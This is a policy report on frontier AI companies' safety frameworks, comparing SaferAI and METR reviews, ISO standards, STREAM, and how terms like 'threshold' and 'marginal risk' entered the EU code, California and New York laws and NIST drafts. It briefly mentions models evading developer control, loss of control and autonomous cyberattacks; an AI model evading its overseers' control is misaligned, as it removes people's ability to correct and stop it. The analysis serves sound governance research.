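| Company | Overall | Setting limits and measuring risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 22% |
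| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best of all companies combined | 51% | 28% | 75% |

For the last row, the researchers added up the highest grade any company achieved on each criterion, as if one framework had earned them all. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would therefore score 51%, nearly three times the median.

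### Whether the yardstick is fair

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and write that low scores may be natural in so young a field. A comparison with aviation shows how far the benchmark is from current AI practice. The aviation industry limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, which Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, convert to about one in 114,155 years of operation. AI developers lack the failure records needed to support such a limit, so marking them down for not stating a probability penalizes them for lacking a method that nobody has.

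The researchers answer that AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents, as aviation did, because the first serious accident might be irreversible. That is a good reason to want a number, but it doesn't help anyone calculate it.

The 51% ceiling is a better answer to the complaint of unfairness, because it compares the companies with one another instead of with airlines. The complaint does hold for setting limits and measuring risk, where even the best of all twelve companies combined reaches only 28%, so there is little for anyone to copy. In governance, the combined score is 75% and the median is 20%. Only G42 describes a formal management committee for AI risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit, though neither practice requires any advance in the science of AI.

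The ceiling may still be somewhat too high, because for 24 of the 65 criteria the best grade went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered leaders in model capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Companies with weaker models are under less pressure to carry out what they promise, which makes it easier to promise a lot.

The scores have other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The researchers graded documents, so a careful company that writes little scores badly, and a company that breaks its promises loses no points. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without publishing the model report that its framework had led people to expect. A company can also score well for having a threshold too high to catch anything. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Some figures in the paper's discussion differ from those in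 its tables by up to four points, so the order of the companies that scored between 16% and 21% means little. Anthropic's top score is for the version of its policy that still contained the pledge to pause, and Meta has since rewritten its framework too.

### Why METR found more agreement

METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements* covered the same twelve companies and found much more in common among them. METR recorded which of nine elements each policy contains, such as capability thresholds or a plan for updating the policy. The next table shows some of its counts beside the grades for similar criteria.

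| Element | Policies that have it, by METR's count | Grades from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 12 of 12 | median of 20% for governance |
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 of 12 | 10% to 40% |
| Protection of the model's files | 11 of 12 | 0% (xAI and Naver) to 74% (Amazon) |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 of 12 | 10% or less for seven companies |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | 25% or less for eight companies, 50% for the rest |
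| Full elicitation, meaning tests designed not to underestimate a model | 7 of 12 | 0% for five companies, up to 90% (OpenAI) |

The two reviews agree well on elicitation, where METR found the element in seven policies and Stelling and colleagues scored five companies at zero. Elsewhere METR's method makes the companies look more alike. The reviews judge xAI's protection of its models' files differently, for example, though each is correct by its own rules. METR counts xAI among the eleven companies that protect these files, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

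Capability thresholds are a more serious case, because they are the core of a framework. METR includes xAI among the nine companies that have them and quotes a sentence about quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize". According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The timing may be a coincidence, but counting which elements a framework contains does not show that anything changed.

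Counting versus grading does not explain all of the disagreements. METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI the joint highest grade for them, based on its statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The framework's wording is probably part of the reason the two reviews disagree. Stelling and colleagues also reported that no company sets a measurable limit for its safeguards, although xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions looks like one. They may have classed it as a measure of the model's risk.

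### Frameworks beside international standards

Ziosi and colleagues, in a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with the standards that other industries use to manage risk. The main standards were ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The memo does not score the frameworks. Three of its authors work at SaferAI, so where it agrees with the SaferAI study, it is not independent confirmation.

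Under the standards, an organisation decides how to measure the likelihood and consequences of a harm, then sets its limits in those terms. The frameworks instead define thresholds by ability and leave the connection to likelihood and consequences mostly implicit, so levels may not be comparable even within a company. Anthropic's old thresholds CBRN-4, for weapons, and AI R&D-4, for automated research, share a number, but the policy doesn't establish that they represent the same amount of risk. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's "High" levels in biology and cybersecurity.

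The memo also points out that AI companies use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. In the standards, "risk evaluation" is a later step, in which an organisation compares its analysis with its limits and decides whether the risk is acceptable. An auditor with a background in the standards who reads that a company has "completed its evaluations" could think the company has judged the risk acceptable, when it has only finished testing. The ambiguity matters more now that the largest developers are planning a body that would accredit auditors.

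Older fields also lack a shared definition of risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the standard for medical devices defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Professions with decades of practice have managed without a single definition, which suggests that AI companies could too, if each states which one it uses. OpenAI at least refers to marginal risk, but the other four companies mostly leave their definitions implicit.

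Ziosi and colleagues don't recommend that companies simply adopt the standards, which predate general-purpose models and were written for systems with a particular purpose. The general standards lack several things that some frameworks have, including procedures for reporting incidents and early-warning tests that trigger deeper ones. They also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 within months, according to METR's index of company policies.

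### Two proposals for firmer definitions

A standard for reporting tests would be easier to agree on than a standard for risk, and one already exists for chemical and biological benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things a company should disclose about such a test, and was developed with feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Each item earns one point, half a point or nothing. Five people tried a near-final version on two published model reports, and the team then clarified the wording so that different reviewers would give similar grades.

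The most useful item for threshold decisions covers which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the dangerous ability. For full credit, a company has to give the score ranges, justify them, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test. In the team's worked example, novices score 60% on a set of laboratory questions. A model that scores less almost certainly lacks expert-level skill at troubleshooting, while one that scores more needs further testing. If the imaginary company had used that rule, everyone would have known in advance that a score like its 14 out of 20, or 70%, would not settle the question by itself.

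Other STREAM items would prevent false comparisons. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a modified version of ProtocolQA, a public benchmark, with the multiple-choice questions made open-ended to increase the difficulty. Another company's score on the original benchmark would have the same name but measure something easier. STREAM also asks companies that compare a model with people to report who those people were and how the testers got them to do their best. Companies can withhold hazardous details if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, has seen them and confirms what it saw.

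STREAM only partly addresses the second of the three checks, whether companies measure the same thing. It doesn't cover uplift trials or red teaming in any detail. It grades the report, not the test, so a company can get full marks for a clear account of a bad test or a dangerous model.

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes replacing the thresholds themselves. He argues that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" in the first version of its framework. He cites UK government guidance that thresholds should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree". This standard is close to the check this reference calls "same verdict".

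Pistillo's remedy is a standard list of precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. The imaginary company's water-utility threshold might break down into mapping a network, finding a weakness in it and moving from one machine to the next. Each skill is easier to test than "carrying a person through most of the attack". A company would promise to apply safeguards once a model had a particular set of these skills, well before it had the final ability. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum find a first consensus, which official standards bodies would then refine.

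Pistillo also considers objections. Experts may not agree on which skills lead to disaster, and the list would need constant revision. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, so one begun in early 2025, when he wrote, would be finished around 2028. It might be quicker to define "meaningfully improved assistance" properly. He replies that developers could start with the skills they already agree on, and he cites a precedent in which an industry consortium's test of servers' energy efficiency later became part of an ISO/IEC standard.

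Like the Forum's bottleneck assessments, the proposal depends on experts picking the right skills. But if they missed one, a shared list would still be easier to correct than six undefined uses of "significant". The five tasks in the Forum's cyber report are probably the closest thing to such a list so far.

### The vocabulary outside the Forum

Six of the twelve frameworks come from companies outside the Forum, which use the shared words less consistently than its members do. G42 and Magic come closest to the members' usage. G42's biological threshold concerns an individual with only introductory experience of biology, and Magic's concerns a non-expert who could make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help. Both fit the Forum's core threshold for novices. Neither definition, as METR quotes it, gives a baseline for measuring the model's help.

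xAI shares the members' concerns but expresses its limits differently, with scores on named benchmarks. It is also the only company to have published a step-by-step account of how a model could contribute to a chemical or biological attack, according to Stelling and colleagues. Outsiders can use an account like that to judge whether the company is testing the right things, which the word "uplift" alone doesn't tell them.

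Nvidia and Cohere use the same words as the other companies for different subjects. Nvidia calculates risk as likelihood times severity times "observability", a factor that neither ISO 31000 nor the medical standard includes. Its list of potential frontier risks includes large-scale unlawful discrimination as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere's framework covers malware, material that sexually exploits children, discriminatory results and insecure code. These are serious problems, and a company that sells software to businesses has good reason to put them first, but a Cohere risk assessment covers little of what an Anthropic one would. Cohere also grades the likelihood and severity of harms as low, medium, high or very high, so its "high" describes a harm, while OpenAI's "High" describes a model's ability.

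Chinese developers are harder to compare because most have published no framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published none, according to Stelling and colleagues, and three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had none either. In the separate Chinese commitments, which Pistillo quotes in English, 17 developers promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines". A baseline there seems to be a minimum standard of safety. In the Forum's documents, it is the set of tools that people have without the model, so translating both with the same word would confuse two ideas.

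Laboratory research in China is closer to the Forum's usage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, a Chinese laboratory's report on 13 Chinese and American models, divides cyber risk almost as the Forum's two cyber thresholds do, into "uplift risk", where AI assists human attackers, and "autonomy risk", where AI agents attack by themselves. The laboratory measured only autonomy risk. Its benchmark has four increasingly difficult sets of hacking tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 0.335 out of 1. The report concludes that the models had limited ability to attack by themselves but could be "powerful tools for human attackers". It describes no trial with human attackers, so it infers uplift from what the models did alone, as do most of the American companies' own cyber assessments.

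The results should be read with care, because the text reports that every model failed against production-grade defences, while the table shows three models succeeding on a third of the defended tasks. The results are also out of date as a measure of the frontier, since the newest models tested date from late 2025. No model tested completed a full multi-stage attack, but Mythos Preview did so on AISI's network a few months later.

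The laboratory also counts persuasion among its five main risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so a Chinese and an American report on "frontier risk" from that period could use the same terms but cover different dangers.

### The companies' case for flexible wording

Microsoft has defended qualitative thresholds most plainly, writing that they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while people are still learning how to assess frontier risk. Anthropic's trouble with biology supports that argument, and the Forum's concern about handicapping careful companies is another argument for them.

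This defence answers the low grades for missing probabilities. A company that published probabilities today would be guessing, and the ceiling of 28% indicates that no competitor has a method it could borrow. The defence also answers much of the complaint about loss of control, where the median grade for safeguards was 6% because companies mostly describe research plans. Nobody has established which safeguards would work against a highly capable model that resists control.

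The need for further research doesn't excuse leaving "severe" undefined. Developers can decide how many deaths make a harm severe without it, as OpenAI and xAI have both done. Qualitative thresholds can also be precise. Meta scored 75% for outcomes described in words, and G42 scored 90% for a verbal description of the thieves its security should defeat. OpenAI even has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

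Microsoft's argument is also about thresholds, but many of the low grades concern what happens after a model crosses one. A company that is unsure when a model becomes dangerous can still state what it "will" do, rather than what it "may" do, once it decides that a model is dangerous. Scientific uncertainty also does not explain why so few companies name the person who makes that decision or anyone who could overrule it.

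Google DeepMind and xAI both weakened the wording of their frameworks. An earlier version of Google's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for AI research, but version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from "historical rates". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it had abandoned its pledge to pause. If Google found the old figure unworkable, it could have explained why without losing any flexibility.

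## How industry wording reaches law, and what the companies gain

When AI companies' safety frameworks were purely voluntary, the vague terms in them had no legal force. Since 2025, lawmakers and officials have put some of the same words into an EU code of practice, US state laws and draft American standards. They sometimes left companies to define a term and sometimes gave it a definition the companies had not chosen. Comparing the texts shows where each happened, but often not why, because similar wording can come from lobbying, a common source or people on both sides reading the same papers.

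### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", but says little about how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies the detail. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

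Members of the Frontier Model Forum would recognise most of the chapter. A signatory writes a safety framework, sets risk tiers, tests its model against them and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The law firm Kennedys notes that the framework should cover models in development as well as those on the market. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, describes lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment just before release.

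The EU also made its own additions. Every signatory has to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI restored manipulation to its list only in the document it wrote for legal purposes, so here the law changed the company's list.

The tiers have to describe what a model can do in terms that testers can measure. A signatory must also leave a safety margin. If the imaginary company thinks a model becomes dangerous when it completes 14 of the 20 practice tasks, the company might have to act at 11 or 12, in case the tests missed part of the model's ability.

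The code gives no figure for deaths, damage or probability, but each company has to justify its tiers and its judgement of acceptable risk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company's own judgement is therefore not final, whereas under the Seoul commitments it was.

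The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. Developers did not draft it, but some of the experts already knew the companies' vocabulary well. Yoshua Bengio, who had said in 2024 that regulation would have to accompany the Seoul promises, chaired one working group. Marta Ziosi, first author of the Oxford memo that compared the frameworks with international standards, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI were vice-chairs of two others. People with that background would probably have reused the frameworks' terms without any lobbying.

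The Commission gave companies special access by holding separate workshops for model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that civil society organisations had much less opportunity to influence the code. Meta still refused to sign it, arguing that it went far beyond the act.

### California and New York

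California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which earlier versions of the bill called a "safety and security protocol". The Frontier Model Forum was using the final name by June 2025, after dropping the word "safety". The match is weak evidence of influence on the bill's content, since the duty would be much the same under either name.

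The duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its model files. The act does not prescribe any particular threshold or safeguard.

A company also has to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't name the Forum, but the Forum's briefs are the most obvious source of such practices for its members. The briefs began as voluntary advice and now have a small role in a legal duty.

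The legislature did define the harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

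New York adopted similar wording through amendments. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after the legislature agreed to amendments that removed the ban and replaced much of the text with California's, including the term "frontier AI framework". The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). It goes further than California's in some respects, creating a supervisory office and setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

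The ban was the provision that mattered most for the meaning of "intolerable", because it would have let the state judge a risk too high even if the company's own framework allowed it. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban. Technology companies and investors lobbied against both bills, so what the two states left out is better evidence of industry influence than the vocabulary they adopted.

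The figures for severe harm suggest the opposite. The table compares the states' numbers with those that companies and governments use elsewhere. The British figures come from a national list of emergencies, which the Frontier Model Forum cited as an example of how governments define large-scale risks.

| Who set the figure | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | death or grave injury of thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars |
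| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | more than 1,000 deaths | tens of billions of pounds |
| Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | "many people" | tens of billions of dollars |
| xAI | more than 100 deaths | over $1 billion |
| New York, bill of June 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | at least $1 billion |
| California, and New York as amended | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion |

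An incident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic in California but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The states adopted the industry's word "framework" but set a lower figure for the harm it covers. That figure determines which risks a framework has to address, but not when a company has to stop. OpenAI has put California's figures in its legal document but still chooses its own tiers.

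### Two drafts of an American guideline

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can't fine AI developers. But it published two drafts of the same guidance, and several groups published their comments, so outsiders can follow the changes more closely than they can for the state laws or the European code.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in its first draft, advised each developer to define a risk threshold for every threat it had identified, to weigh the model's benefits against the risk, and to name the level of risk that "the organization considers unacceptable". So before the Forum commented on the draft, government officials had already proposed letting companies decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

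In comments sent that September, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked whether the draft's advice to compare a model with other available tools amounted to a "marginal risk" approach. It also asked for more detail on which outside experts to consult. It wanted NIST to distinguish a model from the finished product built around it, and to stress that publishing test details could help attackers.

Five GovAI researchers, including Schuett and Williams, responded to NIST's draft in a submission also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They advised NIST not to let a comparison of risk estimates with risk thresholds determine whether a developer releases a model. They wanted the guidance to include capability thresholds and to recommend safety frameworks of the kind promised at Seoul.

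NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft, appeared in January.

| Subject | First draft | Comment | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | comparison with other tools, without the term | the Forum asked whether this meant "marginal risk" | the whole document applies to "marginal risk" |
| Limits | a risk threshold for each threat | GovAI researchers asked for capability thresholds | safeguards matched to capabilities, with no practice on risk thresholds |
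| Test methods | enough detail to reproduce each test | the Forum asked for more emphasis on the dangers of disclosure | the same level of detail in a company's records, but less in public reports where it would endanger the public |
| Accidents and misaligned models | outside the scope | MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for future guidance | outside the scope |

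The first row is the best documented match between a Forum request and a government text. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists "Underscoring a Marginal Risk Framework", a change the Forum had requested, among the main changes. But NIST had received comments from more than 70 experts, and others had already defined the term. The Forum had pointed NIST to the definition in a report by another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NIST cited that report for the term, along with an academic paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on openly released models.

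Other groups also saw their own advice in the new draft. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta that promotes open models, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In its response to the first draft, the AI Alliance had recommended building on several existing frameworks, including the Forum's best practices. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the centre's earlier feedback. Because several groups found such matches, a match alone is weak evidence that a particular group's advice shaped the draft.

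The second row matters more for how companies make decisions, and the Forum's letter doesn't mention the subject. The new practice of matching safeguards to capabilities is close to what the GovAI researchers wanted. NIST did not take all their advice. It doesn't ask developers for a safety framework by that name in any of its practices, though it does recommend aligning public reports with the Seoul commitments.

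NIST's reliance on the companies is clearest in its examples. Where it advises developers to publish their methods and results, it cites a Google DeepMind paper, an Anthropic model card and OpenAI's report on GPT-4, all of which describe the companies' tests of their own models.

The guidance also lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, five days after NIST released the second draft.

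### The Forum's proposal for a testing standard

The Forum commented on two other projects at NIST. In December 2024, when the agency asked about AI models built for chemistry and biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) recommended starting from threat scenarios, finding the technical bottlenecks in them, and using benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies to measure whether a model removes those bottlenecks. The Forum's own taxonomies, published less than three weeks later, follow the same approach. But the letter lists four stages in making a biological threat (design, build, test and release) and the corresponding taxonomy lists six, so the Forum was still settling its vocabulary when it offered it to the government.

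The other project is a general standard for testing AI. NIST released an outline in 2025, designed to fit with international standards, and promised to consider comments for its first public draft if they arrived by 12 September. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) has that date. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

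The Forum argued that general-purpose models need separate treatment. Its example of a narrower system was a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Such a program takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer, so a standard can specify in advance what to test. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, including the dangerous things. The Forum therefore asked for an appendix on advanced models that would draw on "these and similar emerging practices". By "these" it meant four of its own technical reports, and it especially recommended the two on capability assessments and third-party assessments. It also wanted the standard to explain marginal risk, and suggested passing the draft to the committee that writes international AI standards.

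If NIST and the committee agreed, a practice that began inside six companies could become a Forum report, then American guidance, then an international standard. A company in California could then cite the same practice under all three headings listed in Senate Bill 53. This route is conjecture, because the letter shows only what the Forum wanted. Other groups were also trying to influence NIST. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Leadership Conference Letter to National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025) was sent on the same day on behalf of a coalition of more than 240 organisations.

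### The White House accord

The newest text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, borrows from a different industry. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, did not sign. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

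These terms come from financial auditing, where auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules, so unless someone else supplies some, auditors will probably have to use the company's own framework. Such an audit can establish whether a company kept its commitments, but not whether those commitments were sufficient.

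### Which risks count

The wording could benefit companies in several ways, starting with the choice of risks. The Frontier Model Forum looks for four features in a risk: added danger, severe and large-scale harm, a credible path to that harm, and speed or irreversibility.

Biological weapons have all four features. If employers across a country used a model to screen job applications, and it unfairly rejected thousands of people a month, the harm would be credible and large in scale. But it would build up too slowly to meet the speed criterion, and it probably wouldn't count as added danger, because older hiring software was biased too. A framework built on the four features would leave this harm to the AI company's other policies, which might have no rule for delaying a release.

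A company benefits from this division because its strictest promises cover events that have not happened, while more ordinary rules cover harms that customers already report. The Frontier Model Forum justifies the division by saying that conventional risk management can handle most risks and that frameworks add a further layer for extreme ones. It also argues that governments everywhere recognise the dangers of weapons and attacks on infrastructure, whereas views of other AI risks vary between cultures. In its 2024 letter, the Forum acknowledged that marginal risk is the wrong test for bias, because whether a system is biased at all matters more than whether it is worse than the alternatives.

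The Forum's three domains (weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour) seem to come from a small community that included the companies. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Toby Shevlane and colleagues discussed similar dangers. Its authors included academics, GovAI researchers and employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, seven companies negotiated voluntary commitments on testing with the White House. President Biden's executive order that October gave almost the same three examples as the Forum: lowering the barrier for non-experts to make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The order came 20 months before the Forum's report, but that doesn't prove that the list began with the government.

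Officials have also departed from the industry's list. NIST's first draft covered sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, which are outside the Forum's domains, but left bias and discrimination to other guidance. Early drafts of the EU code included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess, but the final version does not. That change benefits companies, and civil society groups objected to it, but the public record doesn't establish who persuaded the drafters. MIRI, a research institute focused on the danger of losing control of AI, wanted NIST to extend its guidance to accidents and misaligned models.

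### Capability in place of risk

A company that sets its limits by capability never has to publish the probability of disaster it is willing to accept. All the main texts now allow this. California asks for thresholds that identify dangerous capabilities, and the EU code's tiers describe capabilities, even though the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

In the second draft, NIST still advises developers to estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, taking into account how many people might attempt it. But the draft no longer includes a practice of setting a limit for the result. Instead, developers consider their own "risk tolerances", which the draft does not quantify.

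Here the public evidence favours an origin outside the companies. Schuett and colleagues made the request, and two of them had written the 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which recommended using risk estimates to inform decisions but not to settle them, because nobody can yet make reliable estimates. A sceptic might add that one of the five had worked in Google DeepMind's public policy team. The argument is still sound, though, and the companies' interest in its conclusion means only that they had no reason to argue against it.

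### The baseline

Companies also gain if the law adopts a baseline that rises as new models are released, because each model then appears to add little risk. The Frontier Model Forum recommended in 2025 that evaluators consider a system's risk relative to "other available applications and resources, including non-AI tools". NIST similarly counts existing models among the tools already available to attackers.

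California's definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. Suppose the imaginary company's model gives detailed instructions for breaking into a water utility, and a rival's chatbot already gives the same ones. Under a moving baseline, the new model adds almost nothing. Under California's definition, the rival's chatbot would not count, so the company could use the exclusion only if a source such as a website or textbook had the same instructions.

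This limits, at least in principle, the risk creep that moving baselines allow. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't settle how to compare two models that carry out an attack themselves, and the company still chooses the baseline for its own thresholds. But the exclusion shows that lawmakers did not adopt the industry's version of marginal risk unchanged.

Kapoor and colleagues, the academics who defined the term, argued that research had not yet shown how much danger openly released models add to existing technology such as web search. Their argument protected open models from restrictions, but the largest American companies mostly sold access to closed ones. So Meta, which released its models openly at the time, had more to gain from it than OpenAI or Anthropic.

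### Fines for breaking one's own rules

In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This penalty goes well beyond the Seoul commitments, but it also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones.

Suppose the imaginary company promises in its framework that its safeguards will "reliably prevent" misuse, then releases the model that gave the forbidden help in 3 of 200 attempts. The state's attorney general could argue that safeguards with a 1.5% failure rate are not reliable. If a rival had promised only to "consider" further safeguards, it could release an equally capable model with weaker ones, and the attorney general would have much less to enforce. The fine is also small. A developer that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, earns $1 million in about 18 hours.

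The act has some protection against backsliding. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act also bars companies from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Companies can also limit their legal exposure by keeping a separate document for legal purposes, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. Separating the two is sensible, since a company may want to promise more than the law requires, but it may also prevent regulators from enforcing the stronger promises.

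Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause eight weeks after the act took effect, but nothing in its published reasons links the decision to the fine. The pledge was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, and by then the company had a separate document for the law.

### Whether this is capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that would shut out open competitors. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic in 2025. Campaigners such as Corporate Europe Observatory fear the opposite kind of capture, in which companies help write rules so mild that they change little.

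These theories predict different laws. If LeCun is right that the largest companies wanted to exclude rivals, the rules should be expensive for small developers. But California's framework duty applies only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and the large companies already did most of what it requires. One reason Anthropic gave for endorsing the bill was that it would formalise existing practice. The state laws therefore fit the campaigners' theory better than LeCun's. They would also fit an innocent explanation, that cautious legislators began with practices they knew were workable.

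Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and 13 named direct advocacy. An issue brief that defines "threshold" or "uplift" could set an agenda, since officials who adopt the word tend to ask the questions that go with it. But the study reports experts' opinions and does not trace particular words into particular laws.

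Defenders of the companies reply that only developers have the necessary knowledge. That is largely true of how models behave and how to test them, but less true of weapons. In its first draft, NIST noted that information about chemical and biological threats may be closely guarded, and that developers may not have the experts to assess those threats. Technical knowledge also doesn't help anyone decide how much danger the public should accept.

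Another reply is that a common vocabulary lets outsiders compare companies, regardless of who created it. The reviews by METR and SaferAI partly support this, because the frameworks had similar parts that the reviewers could compare.

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum stated that acceptable risk is a matter for public debate. This also counts against the charge of capture, because an organisation that wanted to keep the decision for its members would hardly have said that. But no later title on the Forum's publication list concerns how the public might decide, and the lack of progress suits the members whether or not anyone intended it.
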